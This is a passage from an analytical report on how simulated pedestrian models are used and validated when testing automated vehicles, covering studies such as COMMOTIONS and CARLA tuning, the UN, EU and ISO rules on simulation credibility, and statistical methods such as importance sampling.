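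The refined pair still collided in 8.3% of runs. The researchers set up the runs to produce conflict, so this figure does not estimate how often turning cars hit people. They made pedestrians keep heading for the other side and gave them random starting speeds of up to 4 metres per second, which is a fast run. They also simulated both the driver and the pedestrian, so a developer testing driving software has to replace the simulated driver with that software. The simulated pedestrian then interacts with a driver it never trained with.

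### COMMOTIONS against two controllers

Yueyang Wang and colleagues searched for dangerous combinations of individual pedestrians and moments without altering how the pedestrians behave. They used the COMMOTIONS model, in which simulated pedestrians weigh possible moves based on noisy perception. Before the search, they compared it with CARLA's built-in walker in ordinary encounters at a zebra crossing.

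Each pedestrian model was tested with two controllers. Autoware is a complete open-source driving system that detects pedestrians and adjusts its speed for them. CARLA's own driving agent follows a route and makes an emergency stop when something comes within a set distance, but it does not actively yield. Each pairing was run 20 times at each of four starting TTAs, for a total of 80 runs. For COMMOTIONS, each set of 20 runs used five simulated individuals, who each crossed four times.

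The COMMOTIONS pedestrian had no collisions with either controller. It went first in about 10% of runs when the car started 6 seconds away (its time to arrival, or TTA), rising to nearly 100% at 18 seconds. CARLA's walker was hit several times, mostly at TTAs of 10 and 14 seconds, and how often it went first showed no clear trend. With CARLA's agent driving and a TTA of 6 seconds, the car braked harder than 2.5 metres per second squared in more than 80% of runs with CARLA's walker. With the COMMOTIONS pedestrian, such braking occurred in less than 20% of runs at every TTA, and with Autoware driving it almost disappeared.

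The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If the true collision rate were 3.7%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 80 independent runs. These runs were not independent, since each individual contributed four. If an individual's four runs always turned out the same way, there would in effect be only 20 observations, and even a 14% collision rate would have a 5% chance of producing no collisions.

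The pedestrian may also have avoided collisions by being unusually timid. It started 2 metres behind the kerb and needed about 1.5 seconds to reach the road, so a TTA of 6 seconds left about 4.5 seconds once it got there. On the test track in Garching, people accepted 85% of 4-second gaps and 99% of 5-second gaps for a lane of similar width. In Kalantari and colleagues' linked simulators, every pedestrian went first at the zebra crossing when the gap was 5 seconds or longer. The drivers there could give way, which CARLA's agent does not, but a figure of 10% is still hard to reconcile with either result. Yueyang Wang and colleagues call the pattern consistent with earlier studies, and its direction does match them.

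The comparison with CARLA's walker is also flawed, because the researchers could place the walker only at the nearest point on the simulator's navigation map, not where the COMMOTIONS pedestrian started. At its default speed, a walker covers the planned 4 metres to the middle of the lane in about 3 seconds. If it had set off at once from the planned starting point, it would have cleared the lane long before a car 10 seconds away arrived. The collisions therefore suggest that it started further back or paused on the way, and its placement may have caused some of them.

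### The worst moment for each individual

The researchers then looked for dangerous encounters. They drew 100 simulated individuals and, for each, searched for the TTA between 6 and 18 seconds that gave the lowest post-encroachment time (PET). The search used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next value to try. Each individual made 60 crossings in front of CARLA's agent, the only controller that could run such large batches automatically.

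For eight of the 100 individuals, the lowest PET was under the safety limit of 1.5 seconds, mostly when the car started 6 to 10 seconds away. The same individual often crossed safely on another run at the same TTA, so the danger depended on chance as well as the person and the timing. Some slow, cautious walkers had their lowest PET, around 4 seconds, when the car started more than 15 seconds away, because they set off later and took longer to cross.

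Unlike the suicidal pedestrian, the search produces close calls that nobody designed, though these are only as plausible as the 100 individuals themselves. The search does not show that 8% of encounters are unsafe, because it tested each individual 60 times and concentrated on the worst moments. Yueyang Wang's thesis adds that the method is not meant to estimate crash rates and that the models were fitted to encounters without collisions.

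### Tuning one braking distance

Yueyang Wang and colleagues used the eight unsafe encounters as a training set to tune one setting of CARLA's agent, the distance at which it makes an emergency stop. They searched between 4 and 25 metres for the value that delayed the car least. Every encounter also had to have a PET of at least 1.5 seconds and no braking harder than 2.5 metres per second squared.

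They repeated the tuning with two other sets of eight encounters. One consisted of COMMOTIONS individuals with random TTAs. The other used Muktadir and Whitehead's jaywalker, also with random TTAs. They then ran all the tuned controllers against the 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at the TTA that the search had found to be worst:

| Controller | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Encounters with hard braking | Average time lost |
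|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on the eight unsafe encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on eight random encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The researchers conclude that tuning on dangerous but human-like encounters made the car safer and more efficient. Tuning on random encounters left at least one case below the PET limit. Tuning on the jaywalker removed all such cases but made the car brake hard more often and lose more time, which the researchers attribute to the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour.

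### How much the tuning achieved

The improvement over the untuned controller is suspiciously large. Mean PET doubled, rising by about 2.5 seconds, while the car lost less time than before. Since the car was barely delayed in either case, it must have reached the crossing at almost the same moment. The extra 2.5 seconds therefore came from pedestrians crossing at different times.

A change in the car's braking could have led them to do so, but regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. The search picked the lowest of 60 PETs for each individual, and each PET depended partly on chance. If an individual's PET at a given TTA varies between 2 and 8 seconds, the lowest of many runs will be close to 2 seconds, while new runs will average about 5, even if the car has not changed. If the first row of the table reports the runs that the search picked and the other rows report new ones, much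 of the improvement would have appeared without any tuning.

Two other results fit this explanation. The three tuned controllers have similar mean PETs, although they were tuned on very different encounters. In the earlier experiment, the untuned controller braked hard for COMMOTIONS in fewer than 20% of runs, much closer to the tuned controllers' 11% and 17% than to the 83% in the table. Running the untuned controller several more times on the same 100 encounters would show how much of the gain was real.

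The difference between tuning on unsafe and on random encounters is uncertain too. The evidence for it is mainly the lowest PET in each row, a value that comes from a single encounter. The researchers also report more PETs close to the limit after random tuning, which is better evidence. But the controller in the second row had an advantage because the 100 scoring encounters included the eight used to tune it. A fair comparison would use new individuals, and ideally a different pedestrian model.

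Eight encounters are also very few for tuning against a pedestrian that behaves differently each time. A braking distance with a 10% chance of an unsafe result in each encounter would still pass all eight 43% of the time. With 60 values to try, the search could easily settle on one that passed by luck. The hard-braking results suggest that something like this happened. Tuning rejected any value that led to hard braking even once, yet the chosen values produced hard braking in 11 to 38 of the 100 scoring encounters.

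The car also almost never stopped to let a pedestrian cross, although the test took place at a zebra crossing. It lost an average of only 0.05 seconds, whereas stopping from 30 km/h at 2.5 metres per second squared delays a car by about 1.7 seconds, not counting the time it needs to speed up again. Drivers on the street in Leeds lost an average of 2.56 seconds when they let a pedestrian go first. The study therefore tests emergency braking more than how a vehicle and a pedestrian settle who goes first.

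### What the jaywalker costs

Yueyang Wang and colleagues describe the controller tuned on the jaywalker as over-cautious. It lost 0.2 seconds more per encounter than the one tuned on unsafe human-like encounters, which would add only 20 seconds a day for a robotaxi that met 100 pedestrians. It also braked hard in 38% of encounters, compared with 17% for the other controller. This is more serious, since hard braking is unpleasant for passengers and could surprise the driver behind. The tests used each individual's worst moments, however, so hard braking would probably be rarer in ordinary traffic.

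The discomfort may also come more from the controller than from the jaywalker. A car that detects a possible problem earlier would normally slow down more gently, but CARLA's agent can only make an emergency stop, so a longer braking distance gives it more occasions to brake hard. A controller that slowed gently at 25 metres and braked fully only if the pedestrian stepped out might handle the jaywalker without this discomfort.

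The extra caution may have provided some protection, but the study could not show this because the final comparison tested all four controllers only against COMMOTIONS pedestrians. The controllers tuned on COMMOTIONS never encountered a pedestrian who freezes or turns back in the middle of the road. They might well fail with one, since the jaywalker required a much longer braking distance. Scoring every controller against both kinds of pedestrian would show where each performs better or worse.

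The comparison also provides little evidence about adversarial search in general, because the jaywalker ran in its default risk mode with random timing, and no search was used to make it as dangerous as possible. It is best compared with the random COMMOTIONS encounters, which also had random timing. On this evidence, the jaywalker's rules led to a longer braking distance than human-like behaviour did, and no jaywalker encounters fell below the PET limit, although some random human-like encounters did.

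Developers can use adversarial pedestrians to find faults without tuning the vehicle to avoid hitting every one of them. A failure to detect a pedestrian needs fixing, however strange the pedestrian was. If the software detected the pedestrian but had too little room to avoid a collision, the engineer needs to know how often real people behave that way before deciding whether to change the software.

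### A pedestrian that can run and step back

COMMOTIONS, as the Leeds group used it, handles one pedestrian and one car. Ruofeng Wang and colleagues built a pedestrian model for busy multi-lane roads. Like Yueyang Wang's earlier models, it learns the best behaviour it can find within human limits. The simulated pedestrian can stop, walk at 1.2 metres per second, run at 3 or step back at 2, so it can change its decision in the middle of the road.

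The simulated pedestrian notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and judges their distance with a random error. A Kalman filter turns these readings into estimates of position, speed and acceleration. The pedestrian decides what to do every 0.3 seconds and starts to change its movement about 0.35 seconds later on average, a delay that represents the time a signal takes to reach the legs.

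The simulated pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the other side, plus up to 5 for progress along the way. It loses 120 points for being hit, 0.2 points for every second, and 3 points for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle. Running and stepping back carry small penalties because people avoid unnecessary effort.

The pedestrian model learned in a CARLA town with 35 to 45 vehicles, which had target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. The researchers stopped the vehicles from yielding to pedestrians so that the model could not learn to rely on it. Vehicles still braked for traffic lights and queues, but the model could not see the lights.

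### Ten trends

The researchers checked the model for ten behaviours that earlier studies had found in people. People hesitate before stepping out and grow impatient after a long wait. They accept more gaps when the car's time to arrival (TTA) is longer, and also when the car is faster at the same TTA. When a car yields, they start sooner if it approaches slowly or stops further away. They sometimes abandon the crossing once in the road, and they run or step back when in danger. On wide roads, they cross in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is heavy.

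The model reproduced the direction of all ten, covering more than the other models in the researchers' comparison. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The clearest example is impatience, which the researchers tested by repeating a gap that the pedestrian had refused at first. They take the rising share of trials in which the pedestrian had crossed as a sign of impatience, but this share is cumulative and cannot fall. Even a pedestrian with a constant 10% chance of accepting each gap will have crossed in 41% of trials after five gaps. A test of impatience has to show that pedestrians still waiting become more likely to accept the next gap.

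The results on traffic density have a similar problem. The researchers classed an episode as low density if no more than two vehicles passed near the crosswalk before it ended, and as high density if at least eight did. Episodes last longer when pedestrians hesitate, retreat or wait between lanes than when they cross at once, so more vehicles pass, and this alone can move an episode into a denser class. The odds of hesitating rose almost twelvefold with each step up in density, but some of that increase comes from how density was measured. Counting vehicles per minute, or counting them before the pedestrian arrives, would avoid the problem.

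The researchers classified every crossing as either in one go or lane by lane, so a rise in the share of one necessarily means a fall in the share of the other. Running increased only slightly with density, and the increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The researchers compared how TTA, speed and yielding affected the model with the button presses from Giles and colleagues' headset experiment. The curves had similar shapes, but the timing and the range of TTAs differed, partly because the simulated pedestrian started from a different position and CARLA's cars did not hold a perfectly steady speed.

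### Why trends are not calibration

Ruofeng Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared patterns with human behaviour and did not fully calibrate the model to human data. This matters to a tester because a model can reproduce a human trend and still get the rates wrong. Suppose that 1% of people accept a 3-second gap and 60% accept a 5-second gap. A model with acceptance rates of 20% and 90% and a model with rates of 0.01% and 5% would both pass a test that checks only whether acceptance rises with the gap. But the first model's pedestrians would step out at 3 seconds twenty times as often as people do, and the second's would almost never challenge the vehicle.

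Some of the trends are also easy to reproduce. Any simulated pedestrian that wants to cross without being hit will prefer longer gaps and move out of the way when a car comes close. Matching these trends shows that the model behaves sensibly, but not that it behaves like a human, because a sensible robot with perfect eyesight would match them too. The tendency to cross more readily in front of faster cars is a harder test, because safety gives a pedestrian no reason to do so.

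The researchers set the rewards by hand, and these rewards imply a strange attitude to risk. A successful crossing and a collision are 160 points apart, and each second of waiting subtracts 0.2 points. Being hit by a car is therefore as bad as waiting 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and the pedestrian should accept a 1.25% risk of being hit to save 10 seconds. The learning algorithm also discounts future rewards by 1% per step, which makes the pedestrian even more impatient. If a step is one decision of 0.3 seconds, the acceptable risk for saving 10 seconds rises to about 8%.

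### What a collision rate of 7.5% means

In 10,000 episodes, the model pedestrian reached the other side 82.3% of the time, failed to cross within a minute 10.2% of the time and was hit 7.5% of the time. CARLA's walker was hit in 23.3% of 2,000 runs in the same traffic. With so many runs, chance cannot explain the difference. The researchers conclude that their model is still hit more often than people are but is much closer to human data than CARLA's walker is.

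It is closer only in that a collision rate of 7.5% is nearer to zero. At that rate, someone who crossed four roads a day would be hit about every three days. In Kalantari and colleagues' experiment, drivers and pedestrians met 1,279 times without a collision, although both were in a hurry. A rate of 7.5% would have meant about 96 collisions. The simulated pedestrian did face harder conditions, because the cars in CARLA did not yield, whereas the drivers in the experiment could brake. But people usually wait when a stream of cars will not stop, and the model's rewards penalize waiting.

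A useful test of whether the pedestrian model is human-like would compare it with people who faced the same traffic in a headset or a CAVE, counting how many crossed, waited or stepped back. A low collision rate would not prove that the model was human-like, because a simulated pedestrian that never left the kerb would have a rate of zero.

When the researchers moved the pedestrian model to a CARLA map it had not seen, it succeeded about as often as before (82.1%), but its collision rate rose to 9.5%. Further training on the new map reduced that rate to 8.2%. The researchers also trained the model in slower, lighter traffic that yielded more often, and it then walked more steadily, with less hesitation and fewer retreats. This shows that the model can adjust to different simulated drivers. The researchers present it as adaptation to local customs, but those customs were CARLA settings, not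 observations from any city.

The pedestrian model has not yet been used to test automated driving software. All the vehicles in these experiments followed CARLA's built-in traffic rules. A driving policy that yields would prevent many of the collisions, but testers would still have to work out whether the vehicle was at fault in the rest. If the simulated pedestrian walked into the car's path in 1% of crossings because it misjudged a distance or was too impatient to wait, a test of 10,000 crossings would contain 100 such cases. A real improvement in the driving policy that prevented two or three collisions would be very hard to detect among them.

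## What regulators and standards ask of virtual tests

A developer can use a pedestrian model with known faults as long as its engineers keep those faults in mind. An authority approving the vehicle did not build the model and needs another reason to trust the results. New rules from the United Nations and the European Union, and a new document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), therefore call for proof that a simulation is credible. Such proof is much easier to provide for a simulated brake than for a simulated pedestrian.

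### Two UN texts, one not yet in force

Governments agree on vehicle rules in a forum run by UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. In June 2026 the forum voted for two texts on automated driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts apply to any system that lets the driver stop watching the road, even if the driver must take over again in some situations.

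The first text is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June, according to the session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). It does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin bringing some or all of it into its own rules, or to give written reasons if it cannot.

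The second is UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), under which countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the forum approved it in June, but in a notice dated 30 July the United Nations (2026) still called R185 a draft. It will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months.

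### A safety case instead of a fixed test

Many vehicle rules specify a test and the result a vehicle must achieve. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the new texts told the forum that these texts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after the vehicle is on the road, and a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The vehicle has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

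The evidence must combine virtual, track and real-world tests. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments are "credible and fit for purpose", according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. A late amendment to GTR 26, dated 10 June 2026 by UNECE, added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the set of linked programs behind a virtual test, including those that model the sensors, the car's physics and other road users. A pedestrian model is part of the toolchain, so its limitations belong in that documentation too.

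This approach leaves room for human-like pedestrian models, since a manufacturer can choose the evidence that suits its claim. It also makes it harder to tune a car to one known test dummy. The drawback is that there is no fixed threshold that a poor pedestrian model would fail, so someone has to notice the weakness by reading the manufacturer's argument.

### Behaviours on a list

Annex 5 of the draft of the new UN rules contains a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours. The table came up in May 2026, when the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users and some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. According to the session report, the table already describes animals as specifically as it does pedestrians and cyclists.

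A manufacturer can use a table of behaviours to check that its tests include cases such as a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road. To simulate that pedestrian, the manufacturer also needs to know how often people turn back and how this depends on the approaching car. Two manufacturers could include every behaviour in the table, and one's simulated pedestrians could still be ten times as likely as the other's to accept a 3-second gap.

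The argument about animals also led to a proposal about children. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* suggests distinguishing road users who know the traffic rules from those who cannot be expected to react predictably to them, "such as children and animals". The safety case would have to allow for both groups, which would be difficult for a manufacturer whose crossing model is based only on adult volunteers. But the proposal is for guidance, and a UNECE summary of the wider guidance document says that guidance adds no new requirements.

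### The European Union's credibility assessment

The European Union has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The current version dates from 24 March 2026, after an amendment earlier that month. Part 4 of Annex III covers the credibility of virtual tools.

SimForge, a simulation company, summarises the obligations in that part. The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain it used to produce data and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. For stochastic models, which involve chance, the manufacturer must describe how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly.

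Most human-like pedestrian models are stochastic. In the Leeds tests, the same simulated individual could cross safely on one run and narrowly avoid being hit on the next. Exact repetition would let an assessor replay the near miss, provided that the driving software also behaves identically. If the vehicle brakes at a slightly different moment, the pedestrian could act differently too.

Describing the variation in a model's results is also useful, but it does not show that real pedestrians vary in the same way. A manufacturer could report that variation correctly and reproduce every run even if the simulated pedestrians stepped into short gaps in traffic far more often than people do.

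Other rules require a comparison with physical tests. SimForge notes that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping defines validation as agreement between simulated and physical results, and that the car-safety programme Euro NCAP scores how closely simulated acceleration follows the measured curve. This works well for a car because an engineer can repeat the same braking manoeuvre on a track and compare the two curves.

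There is no such curve for a pedestrian, because the same person may wait at a gap today and accept it tomorrow. Researchers therefore have to compare large groups of decisions. They would need about 180 accepted crossings in each setting, even if every decision were independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in unsafe crossings as large as the one between Schneider and colleagues' test track and their CAVE.

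### A pedestrian who walks at a fixed speed

European rule-making treats the pedestrian as a moving object. One provision on automated driving in towns and on rural roads requires the vehicle to avoid hitting a crossing pedestrian who walks at up to a set speed, which was the average walking speed. In a joint letter, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and other groups called this a logical error, because about half of all pedestrians walk faster, and proposed the 95th percentile instead.

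The difference can determine whether a car is able to stop in time. Suppose a car at 30 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop, and a pedestrian steps out 2 metres from its path. If both are on course to arrive together, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second steps out when the car is 12 metres away, so it can stop. At 1.8 metres per second, the car is only about 9 metres away and cannot. The letter's claim that the faster half are unprotected is too strong, because a car that brakes for average walkers will also avoid many faster ones, although the provision does not require it to.

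Even with a better speed, this pedestrian steps out regardless of what the car does. This is reasonable for testing detection and braking, but a car could pass without ever having to negotiate with anyone over who goes first. In separate comments on the draft of the 2022 regulation, ETSC also objected that the tests focused mainly on other vehicles, although the rules would allow automated vehicles into cities.

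### ISO's three levels

ISO/PAS 34506, which ISO (2026) published on 7 October 2026, is the most direct attempt to define when a simulator is good enough. It sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a virtual test environment used to evaluate automated driving. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the project, and Transport Canada funded the research behind it.

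Highways News lists the three levels as the performance of the simulation environment, the process of developing it, and its usage. For a crossing model, performance would include how closely its decisions match people's. The development process would include how the researchers collected their data and why they excluded some participants. Usage would cover whether testers used the model only for encounters it can handle.

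Separating these levels makes sense because a model can pass on one and fail on another. COMMOTIONS performed well at predicting who would go first, but a tester would still be misusing it if they placed the simulated pedestrian behind a parked van without blocking the pedestrian's view.

According to ISO, the draft covered both closed-loop tests and open-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions do not affect what happens next. A replayed recording is open-loop, so it can show whether the software detects a person at the kerb but not whether that person would wait.

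Highways News also reports that the document's principles can apply to ships and aircraft. A scheme that general is unlikely to specify how closely a model's gap-acceptance curve must match that of human pedestrians. Qualification under the scheme can support an application under R185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

### Britain and the United States

Britain voted for GTR 26 and is working with the European Commission to extend its approach. Under their proposal, which is based on R185, virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rule-making, a workshop on the idea left several issues unresolved, including levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty and safety margins, and what qualifications authorities and testing bodies need. Participants suggested another workshop in January.

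All of these would come up in judging a pedestrian model. An assessor who has spent years on braking systems may not know that volunteers accepted different gaps when they walked than when they stepped forward to signal a decision. The uncertainty is also much larger than in braking tests. Two careful measurements of a stopping distance might differ by a few per cent, but in Schneider and colleagues' data, the rate of unsafe choices in the CAVE relative to the track was uncertain by a factor of almost four.

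The United States also voted for GTR 26. NHTSA, its road safety regulator, had asked in January 2026 for public comments on technical merit, conflicts with existing American standards, effects on innovation, and relevant data. It did not single out simulated road users. Until the United States adopts GTR 26 into its own rules, the regulation does not require American manufacturers to prove that a simulated pedestrian is credible.

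### A CAVE model reaches the assessor

Once R185 is in force, a manufacturer applying for approval under it might claim in its safety case that the car handles zebra crossings at least as well as a competent and careful driver. Part of the evidence might be a million simulated encounters with a pedestrian model fitted to data that Kalantari and colleagues collected in a CAVE.

The manufacturer would first have to document what the toolchain covers and where it falls short. An honest list of shortcomings would include the fact that the volunteers were young adults who each crossed alone and were told to hurry. It would also include Kalantari's finding that models with parameters from the simulator poorly predicted outcomes on real streets. If the manufacturer also wanted approval under the EU's own regulation, it would need the stored versions, the traceable results and the figures on variation.

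Track and road tests would have to support the simulation. A track test with a mechanical dummy can show whether the real car brakes as the simulated one did, but not whether a person would have stepped out. On the road, cameras on test cars can record who goes first at real crossings, and the manufacturer could compare these recordings with the model's behavior. This would work for common encounters, but recording enough dangerous ones would take far too long.

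The assessor can then run confirmatory tests. In the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the rule, the choice of scenarios depends on the system, its intended operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case. A virtual test should stay within the toolchain's scope. If the assessor chooses a scenario in which a child runs out from behind a van, a model of lone adults at a zebra crossing is therefore unsuitable, and the manufacturer needs other evidence. A narrow scope makes the simulation easier to defend, but other tests must then support more of the safety case.

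A general duty to show that a simulation is fit for purpose would still leave much to the assessor's judgment. If the manufacturer added Schneider and colleagues' comparison to the file as evidence that a CAVE is realistic, one assessor might accept it because the average acceptance rates nearly matched, while another might ask for more tests because of the excess of unsafe crossings in the CAVE.

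Proposed UNECE guidance also leaves open how to compare an automated vehicle with a human driver. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, but no single approach is presumed better. One approach is to run a model of such a driver through the same virtual encounters. If the simulated pedestrians are somewhat too bold, the vehicle and the driver model face the same extra difficulty, and part of the error cancels. If the pedestrians are too timid, neither hits anyone, and the vehicle appears to match a careful driver even though a careless one would also have passed the test. An assessor could check for this by also asking for results from a model of a careless driver.

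After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Checking the pedestrian model against collisions alone would be slow. At Waymo's rate of one crash with an injured pedestrian per 39 million miles, a fleet of 100 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take almost eight years to have one. Near misses are more frequent, so a manufacturer that logged the post-encroachment time (PET) at every crossing could find out much sooner whether real pedestrians crossed with less time to spare than the simulated ones did.

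## What a sufficient validation would have to show

The evidence needed to validate a pedestrian model depends on what the model will be used for. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the differences between simulated and real tests. They conclude that finding failures, comparing software versions and estimating risk need different evidence. For pedestrians, there is little evidence of any kind. Only 12 of the studies dealt with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, while 56 dealt with camera perception, and just one compared how human participants behaved in real and virtual settings.

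Simulated pedestrians that are too reckless cause collisions that would not happen on a real street, while those that are too careful make the vehicle seem safer than it is.

### Finding faults

A simulated pedestrian used to find faults in an automated vehicle only has to behave in ways that are possible for a person. An engineer can check this from its speed, acceleration and line of sight. A pedestrian that goes from standing to a sprint in a tenth of a second fails the check, as does one that reacts to a car hidden behind a van. A single video of a real person doing the same thing is enough for a behavior to pass.

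Even a very simple pedestrian model can meet this standard. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the Autoware driving system in 14 kinds of situation, leaving out cases in which no car could have avoided a collision. In one, a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and each case was defined only by a starting distance and a walking speed. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs. Its decisions were at fault rather than its sensors, because the researchers had given the software the true positions of everyone around it.

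Autoware had no collisions in 150 runs at a marked crosswalk, but this is limited evidence of safety. Even if the runs were independent, a system with a true collision rate of 2% would have a 5% chance of completing all 150 without a collision.

Testers looking for faults can also choose encounters without regard to how common they are. Suppose the software fails in 5% of encounters with people who step back, and such people make up 1% of real encounters. A test of 500 randomly drawn encounters has a 22% chance of revealing the fault. If the tester instead divides the 500 runs equally among ten kinds of encounter, including stepping back, the chance is 92%. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show that random drawing can have the better chance when the failures occur in a common kind of encounter and the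 tester would otherwise use most of the runs on rare ones.

The number of faults found is a poor measure of how much safer the car has become. In the example, the repair prevents one failure in 2,000 encounters. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use.

### Comparing driving policies

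When a developer compares two policies, the model's collision rates can both be wrong as long as it ranks the policies correctly. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026), a review of research on racing cars, uses the term "performance flip" for cases where the ranking in simulation differs from the real one.

If a model gets the mix of pedestrian behaviours wrong, it can easily reverse the safety ranking of two driving policies. Suppose one policy slows early for anybody at the kerb but speeds up again as soon as its path looks clear, while another brakes late and hard. In a million encounters, the model produces 100 bold people who step into a short gap and 100 hesitant people who stop halfway across. The early-braking policy hits 2% of the bold and 6% of the hesitant, causing 8 collisions. The late-braking policy hits 5% of the bold and 1%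 of the hesitant, causing 6, so it looks safer. If bold people are actually twice as common as the model assumes, the totals become 10 and 11, and the early-braking policy is safer.

The ranking changes when the ratio of bold to hesitant people exceeds 5:3. The developer needs to know only that the ratio is below this limit, not how common each group is. If the human data are consistent with every ratio from 1:2 to 3:1, running more simulations won't resolve the comparison.

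The comparison also needs relative validity for the difference between early and late braking, which takes fairly little data to test. If early braking raises the share of people who cross from 50% to 60%, about 515 independent decisions for each style of braking give a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The ranking of the controllers that Yueyang Wang and colleagues tuned in 2026 has not been checked in this way, since every score came from the same pedestrian model.

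### Estimating collision rates

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) treats safety as a probability. The tester chooses a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimates how often it falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. This estimate depends on what the tester assumes about ordinary traffic, including how often pedestrians make rare and risky choices.

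Simulating ordinary traffic and counting collisions takes too long. If a car hits 2 people in every million encounters, a developer needs 50 million simulated encounters to see 100 collisions. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) points out that the number of runs needed for a given relative precision grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

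Importance sampling gets around this. The tester makes dangerous behaviour much more common than it really is, then gives each resulting failure less weight. If behaviour x has a probability of p(x) on the street and q(x) in the test, each failure that follows from it counts as

p(x) / q(x)

failures instead of one. The estimated collision rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

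Suppose one person in 10,000 steps into a very short gap, and only these people are hit. The tester makes them half of all simulated pedestrians and runs 10,000 encounters. Of the 5,000 people who step into the short gap, the car hits 100. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the weights add up to 0.02. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives 2 collisions per million encounters. With 100 collisions, the margin of sampling error is about 20% either way. Without oversampling these people, the same precision would have taken 50 million runs.

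Suppose the true frequency of such people is one in 1,000. The correct weight is then 0.002 and the correct answer is 20 collisions per million, ten times the estimate. The tester could not detect the mistake from the 10,000 runs, because p(x) is used only to calculate the weights. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the margin of error from 20% to 2%, but the estimate would still be about a tenth of the correct figure.

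The method's estimates are unbiased, as papers on it state, but only for the p(x) that the tester supplies. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) adds the condition that the test must be able to produce everything that real traffic can. If no simulated child ever runs out from behind a van, the estimate omits the collisions that this causes in real traffic, and weighting the other results cannot correct the omission.

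Errors in p(x) can also build up within a single encounter. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates a ratio at every time step and multiplies the ratios together to get the encounter's weight. If the model overstates the human probability of each of a pedestrian's ten decisions by 20%, the weight is 6.2 times too large.

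Weighting runs by how common the pedestrian's behaviour is also lets a tester use adversarial pedestrians to find faults without inflating the estimated collision rate. A pedestrian who walks straight at the car causes many collisions, but hardly anybody behaves that way, so each collision adds almost nothing to the estimate. This works only if somebody has measured how rare the behaviour is.

### Where the real frequencies could come from

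Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, used sensors on buses in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to record 2,973 crossings at places without traffic lights. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to the data and drew simulated pedestrians from it. The data are good for common behaviour, at least around buses. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 does something reckless, there is a 74% chance that none of the 2,973 crossings includes it. How often it happens in the simulation then depends on how quickly the fitted curves fall away.

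Crash statistics are another source of evidence. In the simulated traffic of Liu and colleagues, each driver has a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjust the probabilities of such errors until the simulated crash frequencies match recorded ones. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. They present this as validation, but the agreement mostly shows that the tuning worked. A real test would be to predict the crash rate of a city whose records were not used in the tuning.

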